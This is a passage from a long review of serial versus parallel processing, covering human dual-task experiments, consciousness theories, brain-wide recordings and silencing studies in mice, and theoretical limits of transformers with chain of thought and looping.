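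David Meyer and David Kieras proposed in 1997 that there need be no central limit. In their computer model, EPIC, any number of if-then rules can fire at once, and the firm limits are in the eyes, hands and voice. The delay arises because an executive process holds back the second task, either to follow the instruction about order or, as *Element-level features in conjoint episodes in dual-tasking* puts it, to keep the two tasks from disturbing each other. On this view, centralised control is real, but the serial stage is a policy that can change, so people with the right instructions and enough practice should be able to do both tasks at full speed.

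### What practice can remove

Practice greatly reduces the interference between two tasks done together. In 1999 Mark Van Selst, Eric Ruthruff and Johnston trained six people for 36 sessions. The refractory effect shrank from 353 ms in the first session to about 40 ms, and in one person it disappeared. When the researchers varied the difficulty of separate stages, as Pashler had, the results were still consistent with a bottleneck.

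Eric Schumacher and colleagues, including Meyer and Kieras, reported in 2001 that some people could eliminate the slowdown from doing two tasks at once. Participants pressed one of three keys to show where a circle appeared and said one of three words to identify the pitch of a tone. The tasks were equally important, and participants could respond in either order. After five sessions, some were about as fast on both tasks together as on each alone, which the researchers called "virtually perfect time sharing".

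EPIC predicted this result, but a strict bottleneck can also produce it if the two tasks need the selection stage at different times. Suppose practice cuts selection to 50 ms, and a person needs 100 ms to perceive the circle and 160 ms to perceive the tone. The circle then occupies the selection stage from 100 to 150 ms and the tone from 160 to 210 ms. Neither task delays the other, although the stage still handles one at a time. Ruthruff and colleagues called this a latent bottleneck in 2003. To rule it out, an experimenter has to adjust the timing so that the two selections would overlap. Practice shortens selection, so any overlap becomes smaller and harder to detect.

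Paul Dux and colleagues used brain imaging to study the effects of training. Seven people practiced two tasks daily for two weeks, responding to pictures with finger presses and to sounds with spoken syllables, and were scanned three times. In their 2009 paper, the researchers considered three ways training might help. It might route the tasks around the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. It might split the cells there into a separate group for each task, or it might speed the tasks through the same cells. They found evidence only for faster processing.

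The study fits a latent bottleneck well, but it had only seven participants. The scanner also measured changes in blood flow that take seconds, so it couldn't show two selections queuing on a single trial. In 2015, however, Dux and Kelly Garner reported that training separated the activity patterns of the two tasks across a wider network that included frontal and parietal areas. Practice may well both speed up the bottleneck stage and separate the tasks.

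The gains are also narrow. *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements* found that they did not carry over to other tasks that require choosing an action. People who train on two tasks seem to get better at those tasks without gaining central capacity they could use for others. This is evidence against EPIC's original form, which had no central limit, because performance still drops substantially when people combine new tasks. *Electrophysiological examination of response-related interference while dual-tasking* found that the limits sometimes persist even after extensive practice on very simple tasks.

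### Parallel processes around a serial stage

If perception and movement overlap while selection mostly doesn't, the natural model is a hybrid of parallel and serial processing. The psychologist John Anderson's ACT-R, a computer model of the whole cognitive system, has separate modules for vision, hearing, memory and the hands, which all work at the same time. Each module puts its result into a buffer that holds one item. A central system compares the contents of all the buffers with a set of if-then rules, called productions, and fires a single rule about every 50 ms. That rule may send instructions to several modules.

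ACT-R can explain both the refractory period and why it nearly disappears with practice. An unpractised task needs several rules in a row, so two tasks delay each other. Practice merges several rules into one, which leaves little time in which the tasks can conflict. Michael Byrne and Anderson showed in 2001 that a model of this type could match the time-sharing of Schumacher's participants. EPIC, in which many rules fire at once, can also produce this result.

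Even a centre that fires only one rule at a time can look as if it shares capacity between tasks. If each 150 ms selection in the earlier example consists of three 50 ms rules, and the two tasks take turns, then with no gap between the stimuli the first response takes 450 ms and the second 500 ms. Both tasks slow down, as they would if they were dividing a resource. Whether the centre is serial therefore depends partly on the time scale, and an experiment that can't resolve 50 ms steps won't settle the question.

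Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, developed in the 1980s to explain consciousness, has a similar design. Many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for access to a workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winning content to all the other processes, and Baars identified this broadcast with conscious experience. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later proposed a neural version, in which long-range connections, especially in the prefrontal cortex, suddenly amplify the winning signal, an event they call ignition.

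*The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak, Dehaene and colleagues, 2010) presents a model, built from simulated neurons, that connects the workspace with dual-task experiments. In the model, sensory areas processed both stimuli in parallel, and a memory buffer held the second result. A "router" network, which links stimuli to responses according to the current task, could make only one connection at a time. The simulation reproduced both the average human reaction times and their spread. In this model the router is slow because it has to be able to connect any stimulus to any response, which provides part of the mechanism that critics of the field had found missing.

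In 2011 Ariel Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues generalised this into what they called a human Turing machine. *The effects of Beta-Endorphin*, which borrows the idea, describes it as a machine that takes serial steps, each depending on both the stimulus and the current state. A parallel network determines each step, instead of the table of rules used in a classical Turing machine. Rumelhart and colleagues had taken much the same position in 1986, describing thought as a series of settled states. The hybrid's supporters can cite far better data, but for 25 years the two camps had disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested.

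In these models, timing is also separate from control. A bottleneck needs no controller, because tasks could pass through in the order they arrive, as cars do at a narrow bridge. EPIC has an executive process but no central bottleneck. ACT-R and the global workspace have no component that understands the whole task, but every process in them reads from or competes for a common store, which makes their control centralised by Dijkstra's definition. The refractory period is evidence about the queue, but it provides little evidence about what, if anything, manages it.

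### The Cogitate test

Researchers have tested the global workspace most thoroughly as a theory of consciousness. The Cogitate Consortium compared its predictions with those of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself as an integrated whole and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the design, the predictions and what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results.

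The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each picture faced forwards, left or right, and participants watched for two rare targets. The consortium recorded 120 people with functional MRI, 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 34, all epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

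| Prediction tested | Global workspace | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what people see | Prefrontal activity revealed category, but not identity and hardly orientation | Posterior activity revealed category and orientation |
| How the brain maintains an experience | No prefrontal ignition when the picture disappeared | Posterior activity lasted as long as the picture, but information about orientation did not |
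| Which areas synchronise | No link to prefrontal cortex on the agreed measure, though a later analysis found one | No sustained synchrony within posterior cortex |

The most serious failure for workspace theory came when pictures disappeared. When a blank screen replaces a face, the conscious experience changes, so the workspace should update and the prefrontal cortex should ignite again. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed the predicted response both when pictures appeared and when they disappeared. Weak signals can't easily explain this, because 123 of those electrodes responded when pictures appeared, and the same analysis found the predicted pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere.

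The lack of information about orientation in the prefrontal cortex also matters, because participants plainly saw which way a face was pointing. Researchers could decode the orientation from posterior activity in the patients with about 95 per cent accuracy. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, it should have carried the orientation too. Perhaps it carries only a summary, such as "a face", in which case it would still be a workspace, but with less content than the theory described.

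The results matched integrated information theory's prediction about duration but not its prediction about synchrony, which was closer to the theory's core. The test had a rather poor chance of detecting the predicted synchrony, because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas.

The test provides less evidence about serial processing than its size suggests. Participants saw only one picture at a time, so the design could not show whether the workspace admits only one item. Ferrante and colleagues also say that they tested the theories' claims about where consciousness occurs in the brain, not their core computational claims. A defender could therefore move the workspace out of the prefrontal cortex and keep the rest of the theory. Whether that would be a concession depends on whether the revised theory rules out any possible results. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that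 the consortium declined to give a verdict and that workspace supporters have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

### Ten bits per second

A bottleneck should also limit how much people can get done, and Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that limit at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. They measured how uncertain an observer would be about a person's next actions, counting only differences that affect the task. For example, a fast typist types two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces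 about 10 bits per second.

Tasks with little movement give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 (roughly 2^65) arrangements, so a champion who studied one for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second. A record-holder who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second. The eye has about 6 million cone cells that can each transmit 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in all. Zheng and Meister therefore put the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output at about a hundred million to one.

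The estimate is rough. Zheng and Meister's own table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The result also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of 39 bits per second when measured by sounds and 13 when measured by words. Zheng and Meister reply that the higher figure doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. A factor of five is small compared with a factor of a hundred million, but it would matter to anyone looking for the same limit in every task.

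Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious processing, but their main example is visual development in kittens, which doesn't answer his point about movement.

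The measure also leaves out most brain activity. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it is the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that a person removes each second, so hitting the same key a little harder adds nothing. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced at most 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, although the player's brain was clearly far from idle.

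Zheng and Meister go further and say that central processing "appears to be strictly serial". The low rate does not support this, because parallel processing can be just as slow. A stage that makes one two-way choice every 150 ms passes about 7 bits per second. If two choices share the same capacity, both finish after 300 ms, and the rate is still about 7 bits per second. Similarly, a skilled typist's hands move towards different letters at once, yet the total rate is only 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister base their case for seriality on the refractory period and on evidence that chess masters consider moves one at a time, so it can't be stronger than the dual-task evidence.

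Zheng and Meister show more persuasively that a shortage of neurons can't explain why people struggle with two button presses. A realistic simulated circuit for making simple decisions needs only about 2,000 neurons, and a fruit fly lives its whole life with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Meister told Scientific American that the reason for the limit is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about". He and Zheng suggest that brains evolved to steer an animal through one place at a time and that thinking inherited this design, but they have no direct evidence for it.

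Research on learning offers a more testable explanation. *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* describes a proposed trade-off in how the brain reuses representations across tasks. Someone who already knows one task can learn a similar one faster, but the two interfere when done at once, however many neurons are available. The paper reports that stimulating the prefrontal cortex increased this overlap and helped training carry over to another task. Garner and Dux's finding that practice separates the patterns of two tasks also fits the proposal. If the proposal is right, people work serially because their representations are distributed and shared. Rumelhart and colleagues gave a similar reason in 1986 for why a network can hold only one thought at a time.

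## Brain-wide recordings and distributed coding, 2001–2025

If people work serially because their tasks share the same neurons, it matters how widely the brain spreads its representations. Behaviour gives only indirect evidence about this. Recordings of brain activity are more direct, but they reveal much more about representation than about control.

### The face area and the patterns around it

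In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used functional MRI and found an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that was more active when people saw faces than when they saw assorted objects. According to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*, they concluded that this "fusiform face area" might be specifically involved in perceiving faces, but they did not rule out a role for other structures.

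Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*, argued that the brain codes faces and objects by patterns of activity across a wide area. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless patterns, then split each person's data into even and odd runs. To tell chairs from shoes, for instance, they checked whether the chair pattern from the even runs correlated better with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the one for shoes, a test that guessing would get right half the time.

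The patterns gave the right category in 96 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers left out the cortex that responded most strongly to either category being compared, accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. Within the small region that responded most to faces, accuracy was 83 per cent, and better than chance for every category except shoes. The method also worked when the researchers matched line drawings with photographs, so the patterns did not just reflect brightness or contrast.

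This is strong evidence that information about an object extends well beyond the area that responds to it most, but weaker evidence for distributed representation at the level of neurons. The scanner's slices were 3.5 mm thick, and a piece of cortex that size contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A piece that responds to both faces and houses may contain separate neurons for each.

The imaging data may be unable to settle the dispute. In 2002 Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher published findings that seemed to contradict Haxby's. Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, trained a single network on photographs from an earlier imaging study, and its activity was consistent with both sets of findings. If one system can produce both results, neither result shows which theory is right.

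Brain damage is harder for the distributed view to explain. Some people lose the ability to recognise individual faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. If the whole area coded every category equally, one would expect damage to cause a gradual decline in recognising all of them. Haxby and colleagues admitted that their results left this question open, but added that it was unclear whether damage to a single highly responsive region could cause the condition. *Predicting Performances on Processing and Memorizing East Asian Faces from Brain Activities* describes a broad consensus that face processing depends on a network of regions, with three at its core. This is a compromise in which the work is distributed over several specialised areas.

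### Recording neurons across the mouse brain

Neuropixels probes, thin shanks that can record from 384 sites at once, let researchers ask the same question about individual neurons. *Distributed coding of choice, action, and engagement across the mouse brain* (Steinmetz, Zatka-Haas and colleagues, 2019) recorded 29,134 neurons in 10 mice over 39 sessions and assigned 22,458 of them to 42 brain regions.

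The mice saw a striped patch on the left, on the right, on both sides or on neither. They earned water by turning a wheel to show which patch had the higher contrast, or by keeping the wheel still if there was no patch. When the two contrasts were equal, the researchers rewarded left and right turns at random. The same picture could therefore lead to a left turn, a right turn or no turn. This let the researchers distinguish among neurons that responded to the picture, neurons that fired before a turn in either direction and neurons that fired before a turn in only one direction.

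Six years later the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 12 laboratories, published a much larger survey, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025). It used 699 probe insertions in 139 mice and covered 279 brain areas. The reported total of 621,733 neurons includes signals that mix several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them in 201 regions. In this study a single patch appeared on the left or right, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. In each block of trials one side was four times as likely as the other. Mice chose correctly on 81 per cent of all trials, and on 59 per cent of trials where the patch was invisible and they could rely only on which side had been more common.

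| Signal | Steinmetz and colleagues | Meshulam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Mostly classical visual areas, occasionally frontal cortex, basal ganglia and midbrain | 0.5% of neurons, and no more than about 10% even in visual cortex |
| Choice of direction | Rare, in parts of frontal cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus and midbrain | 4% of neurons, strongest in midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum |
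| Movement | Nearly every region | Wheel speed decodable in 163 of 201 regions |
| Reward | Widespread activity after delivery | Nearly every region |

The percentages for stimulus and choice come from single-neuron tests that held the other variables constant. Analyses that pooled many neurons found stimulus signals in more regions, 104 in one case. The second study found more widespread choice signals partly because the first had left out the cerebellum and most of the brainstem, where the second found some of the strongest choice signals.

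Movement and reward are the most widespread signals, but they may largely be the same signal. Mice lick when they receive water, and Meshulam and colleagues found that activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second, closely tied to the licking. They concluded that movement probably contributed more to the reward signal than any abstract response to reward did.

The stimulus signal appeared far more sequential. It reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 ms, primary visual cortex after 42 ms and higher visual areas after 57 to 78 ms. Midbrain and hindbrain regions followed at about 100 to 120 ms. These recordings don't support the idea that the brain consists of isolated modules or that every region performs every function.

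### Information an analyst can read

Decoding means predicting a variable, such as the side of the patch, from neural activity. Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but the brain may not use it there. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* notes that an area may carry relevant information about a stimulus without being required for the decision.

Correlations between variables can also mislead an analyst about which information a region carries. If a mouse chooses correctly on 81 per cent of trials, an analyst could identify the side of the patch on 81 per cent of trials from a region that carried only the mouse's choice. Meshulam and colleagues warn that their decoding analysis doesn't control for this, so they also ran the stricter tests on single neurons.

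As a check on the wheel-speed results, the researchers tried to use a mouse's brain activity to decode wheel movements from other sessions, including those of other mice. They partly succeeded, because mice speed up and slow down in much the same way on every trial. The researchers subtracted this baseline accuracy before they counted the 163 regions.

Even a perfectly controlled correlation between a region's activity and a choice does not show that the brain uses that activity in the task. The region that makes the choice may send a copy of it, called a corollary discharge, to other regions, which may do nothing with it in that task. Determining whether a region's activity is used requires interfering with the region and seeing what changes.

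### Silencing one region at a time

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*, silenced parts of the cortex in mice performing a task almost identical to the 2019 one. The mice's inhibitory neurons responded to blue light, so a laser aimed through the skull silenced the cortex beneath it. They tested 52 sites across the upper surface of the cortex in five mice.

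Only two areas affected which way the mice turned. When the patches on both sides had equal contrast, silencing visual cortex shifted choices away from the opposite side by 35 per cent, and silencing a frontal area called MOs shifted them by 22 per cent. The mice behaved as if the patch on that side were missing.

The areas with the most movement-related neurons mattered least to whether the mice moved. The activity of 15 per cent of neurons in primary motor cortex and 20 per cent in primary somatosensory cortex predicted that the mouse was about to act, compared with 3 per cent in primary visual cortex. Yet silencing the motor or somatosensory area did not change how often the mice moved, even at nearly three times the usual laser power. Silencing motor cortex only reduced the wheel's peak speed by about a fifth.

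The researchers also used brief pulses to test when each area was needed. Silencing visual cortex impaired performance if it began up to about 130 ms after the patch appeared, and silencing MOs did so up to about 174 ms. The mice began to move at about 273 ms. Because one pulse suppresses the cortex for more than 100 ms, these results show when each area stopped being needed but not when it was first needed. The order suggests that visual cortex finishes contributing before MOs does, so the part of the activity that affects choice is partly serial.

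Zatka-Haas and colleagues then built a model that adds up activity in the two areas to give a score for each direction, Z_L for left and Z_R for right. The scores set the odds of turning against staying still:

P(left)/P(no turn) = e^(Z_L) and P(right)/P(no turn) = e^(Z_R).

In the fitted model, activity in the right visual cortex raises the left score and lowers the right one, while activity in the right MOs raises both scores, but the left one more. Silencing the right visual cortex should therefore cause different mistakes from silencing the right MOs. The invented scores below illustrate this for a patch on the left.

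| Condition | Z_L | Z_R | Turns left (correct) | Turns right | No turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing silenced | 1 | 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Right visual cortex silenced | 0 | 0.5 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Right MOs silenced | −0.2 | −0.8 | 36% | 20% | 44% |

The model predicted that a mouse would turn the wrong way more often without visual cortex, and would mostly fail to turn without secondary motor cortex (MOs). Silencing these areas in real mice produced much the same difference, although the researchers had fitted the model without any silencing data. Reviewers for eLife had major concerns about how to interpret the model. Even so, correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is better evidence that the brain uses a signal than any amount of decoding.

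The researchers acknowledge most of the result's limits. They silenced one small site in one hemisphere at a time, so the other hemisphere might have compensated, or a movement signal spread across the whole cortex might have survived the loss of one part. They also could not reach structures below the cortex.

*Open source laser-scanning photostimulation for neuroscience with Zapit* reports a later experiment that addresses the first of these worries. Researchers silenced 17 pairs of matching sites, one site in each hemisphere, while four mice judged which side's whiskers had received the stronger touch. Silencing during the touch impaired the mice's choices at only two pairs, one in the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers and the other in a frontal motor area. The task was different, but again a sensory area and a frontal one mattered while most of the cortical surface did not.

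The second worry remains, because testing it requires silencing many regions together. *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* reports that seven animals given a drug to do this failed to learn to avoid a lever that brought punishment, while seven controls learned. Such an experiment can show that a function depends on a group of regions even if no single region is indispensable.

Which regions matter can also change with the animal's strategy. Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, analysed data from 54 mice that had to accumulate evidence before choosing a side. Silencing cortex tended to increase the mice's bias towards one side when they were attending to the evidence, and to reduce it when they already favoured one side. A causal map made from one task and one strategy therefore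 doesn't fully describe the brain's architecture.

Meshulam and colleagues recorded more than a few systems active during a given behaviour. They also say their recordings rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems supports that behaviour. The recordings don't establish this, and the silencing experiments suggest that a rather small set of systems on the surface of the cortex determines a choice.

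### Whether any region is in charge

Widespread choice signals are not evidence against a central bottleneck or a central controller, because a single stage that selected the response and then sent it to the rest of the brain would produce them. Global workspace theory predicts this type of broadcast.

The order in which signals appear is a better test, because if the choice were made in one region and passed to the others, it should appear in that region first. Steinmetz and colleagues found that activity in visual cortex led activity in frontal cortex by about 40 ms, but that neither frontal cortex nor midbrain consistently led the other. They could not distinguish when choice signals emerged in frontal cortex, striatum and midbrain, and thought the simplest explanation was a loop between these regions. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues found in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to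 action during decision-making* (2024) that, after training, small groups of neurons in most brain areas accumulated evidence in parallel.

These findings are good evidence for parallel processing within a single decision, and some evidence that no single region among those recorded leads the others. But a region that leads by only a short time is easy to miss, and the leading region could be one the probes didn't reach. The mice made only one decision at a time, so these tasks could not reveal a refractory period.

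Zatka-Haas and colleagues' own model has something like a centre. Visual and frontal cortex send evidence to a downstream circuit, probably below the cortex, which turns it into one choice. Other silencing results hint at a different kind of control. *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation* reports that silencing the retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain, made mice in a context-dependent task lick more often after a touch to the whisker. This region may normally help to hold back responses, a role Rumelhart accepted for the frontal lobes.

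Widespread signals may even be a problem for the decentralised view, if it has to meet Dijkstra's standard of purely local information. Meshulam and colleagues found that, after the earliest responses to feedback, delays were similar across most of the brain, and they took this as a sign of a common signal broadcast to all of it. If regions act on that signal, they are using global information, as the joints of Hinton's reaching figure did, but if they ignore it, its presence is not evidence about control. To find evidence for decentralised control, researchers would have to silence each plausible controller and show that the remaining regions still coordinated the behaviour.

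## Transformers, parallel training and step-by-step reasoning, 2017–2026

Researchers know from a transformer's design that it processes a text in parallel, whereas they have to infer a brain's architecture from recordings and from what happens when they silence parts of it. It is less obvious why engineers chose the transformer's design and what it prevents a model from doing.

### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

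Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary, called its hidden state, after each token. It learns by predicting the next token in existing texts. A text of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 updates in order, because each update starts from the result of the last. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues wrote that this "precludes parallelization within training examples".

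A transformer has no running summary. Each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it, a mechanism called attention. The weight that position i gives to position j is

e^(s_ij) / Σ_m e^(s_im), where s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d.

Here the query q_i and the key k_j are lists of d numbers computed from positions i and j respectively, and the sum runs over all the positions that i can use. A layer can process all positions at once, and the training text already contains the correct next tokens, so the network can train on all 1,000 predictions in one pass.

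With 60 layers, that pass takes 60 steps in sequence instead of 1,000, but each layer compares about 500,000 pairs of positions. Doing more total work in fewer sequential steps suits graphics processors, which have thousands of arithmetic units running in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues reported record translation quality after as little as twelve hours of training on eight of them. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that the advantage disappears when the model generates text, because it still produces one token at a time.

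Hardware efficiency is a third reason for architectures to change, alongside evidence about minds and ideals about organisations. Von Neumann made his 1945 design serial for a similar reason, to make efficient use of the available parts. Parallel hardware had mattered little to the connectionists of 1986 but was very important by 2017.

If the hardware explanation is right, a recurrent network that could train in parallel should do about as well as a transformer. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes a test of this with recurrent networks of up to 7 billion weights, which often beat a transformer of the same size on standard benchmarks. So did Mamba2, a state-space model whose simplified recurrent updates a chip can compute in parallel. This is decent support for the hardware explanation, but it is little evidence about difficult reasoning, because the models were weak by current standards. The largest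 transformer scored 23 per cent on MMLU, a four-option exam on which random guessing averages 25 per cent.

### What a single pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal argued in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that designing any network for massively parallel training will probably limit what it can compute. Theorists describe these limits by comparing networks with circuits, which are made of simple gates wired together without loops.

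The relevant class of problems is called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits with these properties can solve it:

- The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half the inputs are 1), and a gate may have any number of inputs.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.
- The depth stays the same however long the input becomes.

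*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual proof that a transformer's single pass stays within TC0. The proof constructs a small circuit for each part of a layer, then joins the circuits. Attention averages information over the whole text, which requires majority gates, but each layer still needs only a fixed depth. The number of layers is fixed too, so the whole circuit has a fixed depth.

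The proof assumes that the model answers immediately, that it has the same number of layers for inputs of every length, and that it stores each number in about log n bits for an input of n tokens. With a fixed number of bits, the model is limited to AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. Arbitrarily precise numbers can give it more power, but most theorists consider them unrealistic. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to far more precision than anyone could use in practice, so changing the number of bits is unlikely to get around it.

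More importantly, TC0 describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a transformer that handles every input up to some large fixed length. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting these results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

### Five cups and a long series of swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The row changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so cup A ends in position 5. With the first two swaps in the opposite order, A would end in position 3. A recurrent network can follow any number of swaps by storing the current row, which has only 120 possible arrangements, and updating it after each swap.

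A transformer that answers in one pass has only as many steps as layers, so it can't update the row of cups swap by swap. Some problems of this type have a shortcut. Whether a light is on after a thousand flips of a switch depends only on the number of flips, which majority gates can count at a fixed depth. With cups, the order of the swaps matters, so counting isn't enough. Fixed-depth shortcuts still exist for four cups or fewer, but none is known for five.

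Combining the swaps in pairs is faster than following them one at a time, though. The first two swaps together move whatever is in position 1 to 5, whatever is in 3 to 1, and whatever is in 5 to 3, which can be worked out without knowing where any cup is. A thousand pairs of swaps can therefore be combined at the same time, then pairs of pairs, just as eight numbers can be added in three rounds. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million. The depth needed still grows with the number of swaps, though slowly, while a transformer's depth is fixed.

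The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n, where n is the input length. David Barrington showed in 1989 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in that class (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*). *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following five or more identical objects in a video is also as hard as any problem in NC1.

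Under the assumptions above, a single pass provably stays within TC0, and the five-cup problem is provably among the hardest in NC1. The impossibility also depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which nobody has proved. Nearly all complexity theorists expect that they are, but no problem solvable in polynomial time (a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input's length) is known to lie outside TC0.

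Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on a close relative of the puzzle. Transformers and state-space models with a fixed number of layers failed to learn it at longer lengths, while a recurrent network learned it with one layer. Standard state-space models look recurrent but have the same TC0 limit as transformers. When the researchers let the update rule depend more freely on the input, a state-space model needed only one layer and could still be trained in parallel. So the tradeoff between parallel training and power may be milder than its name suggests.

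### Writing the steps down

Chain of thought avoids the limit of a single pass. The model can write out the row after each swap, so the next pass needs only that row and the next swap. A thousand swaps then take a thousand short updates, with the written text serving as the running summary that the transformer design removed.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with input length n. The table includes a later result that lowered the paper's limit for about log n steps.

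| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Five cups, and anything else that takes one reading and a fixed amount of memory |
| About n² | Whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A few steps don't help because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain of them at once. If a model writes ten symbols and each is 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible chains, and the circuit can keep the one in which every symbol follows correctly from what came before. With 1,000 symbols there are 2^1000 chains, which is too many to check this way.

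The gains in the table are proven to be possible with some setting of the weights, but the proofs do not show that training will find it. They also use an idealised form of attention and slightly change how each layer rescales its inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model for a number of passes equal to a high power of n would be impractical.

Most claims that written steps add power depend on conjectures like the one about TC0 and NC1. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved such a claim without relying on a conjecture. If the number of written steps r grows at least as fast as n, then for any ε above zero, some problems can be solved in r^(1+ε) steps but not in r. For example, n^1.01 steps are strictly more powerful than n.

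A rougher version of the argument uses two simulations. An ordinary step-by-step computer can simulate a transformer's n written steps in time n³, and a transformer can simulate a computer that runs for time n⁹ by writing n⁹ steps. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 says that computers can solve more problems in time n⁹ than in time n³, so a transformer must be able to solve more problems with n⁹ written steps than with n. Le and colleagues sharpened this argument by padding inputs with blank symbols, which makes it possible to derive a gap between smaller budgets from a gap between two large ones.

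The result is solid, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from serial computation. A longer chain adds work as well as depth, and the proof uses a theorem about total computing time, so the hierarchy would hold even if all the extra work could run in parallel. Showing that depth itself is necessary still requires a conjecture.

### What a few more layers buy

A transformer can also gain depth by running the same block of layers several times before it writes a token, which is called looping. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that looping helps far more than a similar number of written steps. A block of 8 layers repeated log₂ n times, followed by 9 more layers, can work out where five cups end up after n swaps by combining the swaps in pairs. About log n written steps can't do this if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ. This is probably because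 each loop passes on the network's internal state at every position, while a written step passes on a single token.

If layers don't have to repeat, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 29 layers for 64 swaps, 45 for 1,024 and 85 for about a million. Merrill and Sabharwal say in their introduction that 32 layers can handle 107 tokens, but this ignores the rounding, and their formula guarantees only 64. An 80-layer model could therefore track the cups through far more swaps than anyone is likely to ask about, so the impossibility result is less of a practical obstacle than it sounds.

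They tested this by training transformers on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. For each size of model, they took the best training run and found the longest sequence on which it was at least 95 per cent accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. By their fitted line, 12 layers could handle about 55 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Making the layers wider helped much less. In a six-layer model, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 raised the limit from about 23 rearrangements to about 30. Both fits are good, but they are based on only seven depths and four widths.

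Depth can have other drawbacks. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that 32 layers can decide whether two points are connected in a network of 128 points, but their construction needs 128³, or about 2.1 million, blank tokens as working space. Some problems, such as finding the output of a large logic circuit, appear to need more depth than log n loops provide. Loops also leave no written steps for people to read, so they add to what researchers call opaque serial depth.

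### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

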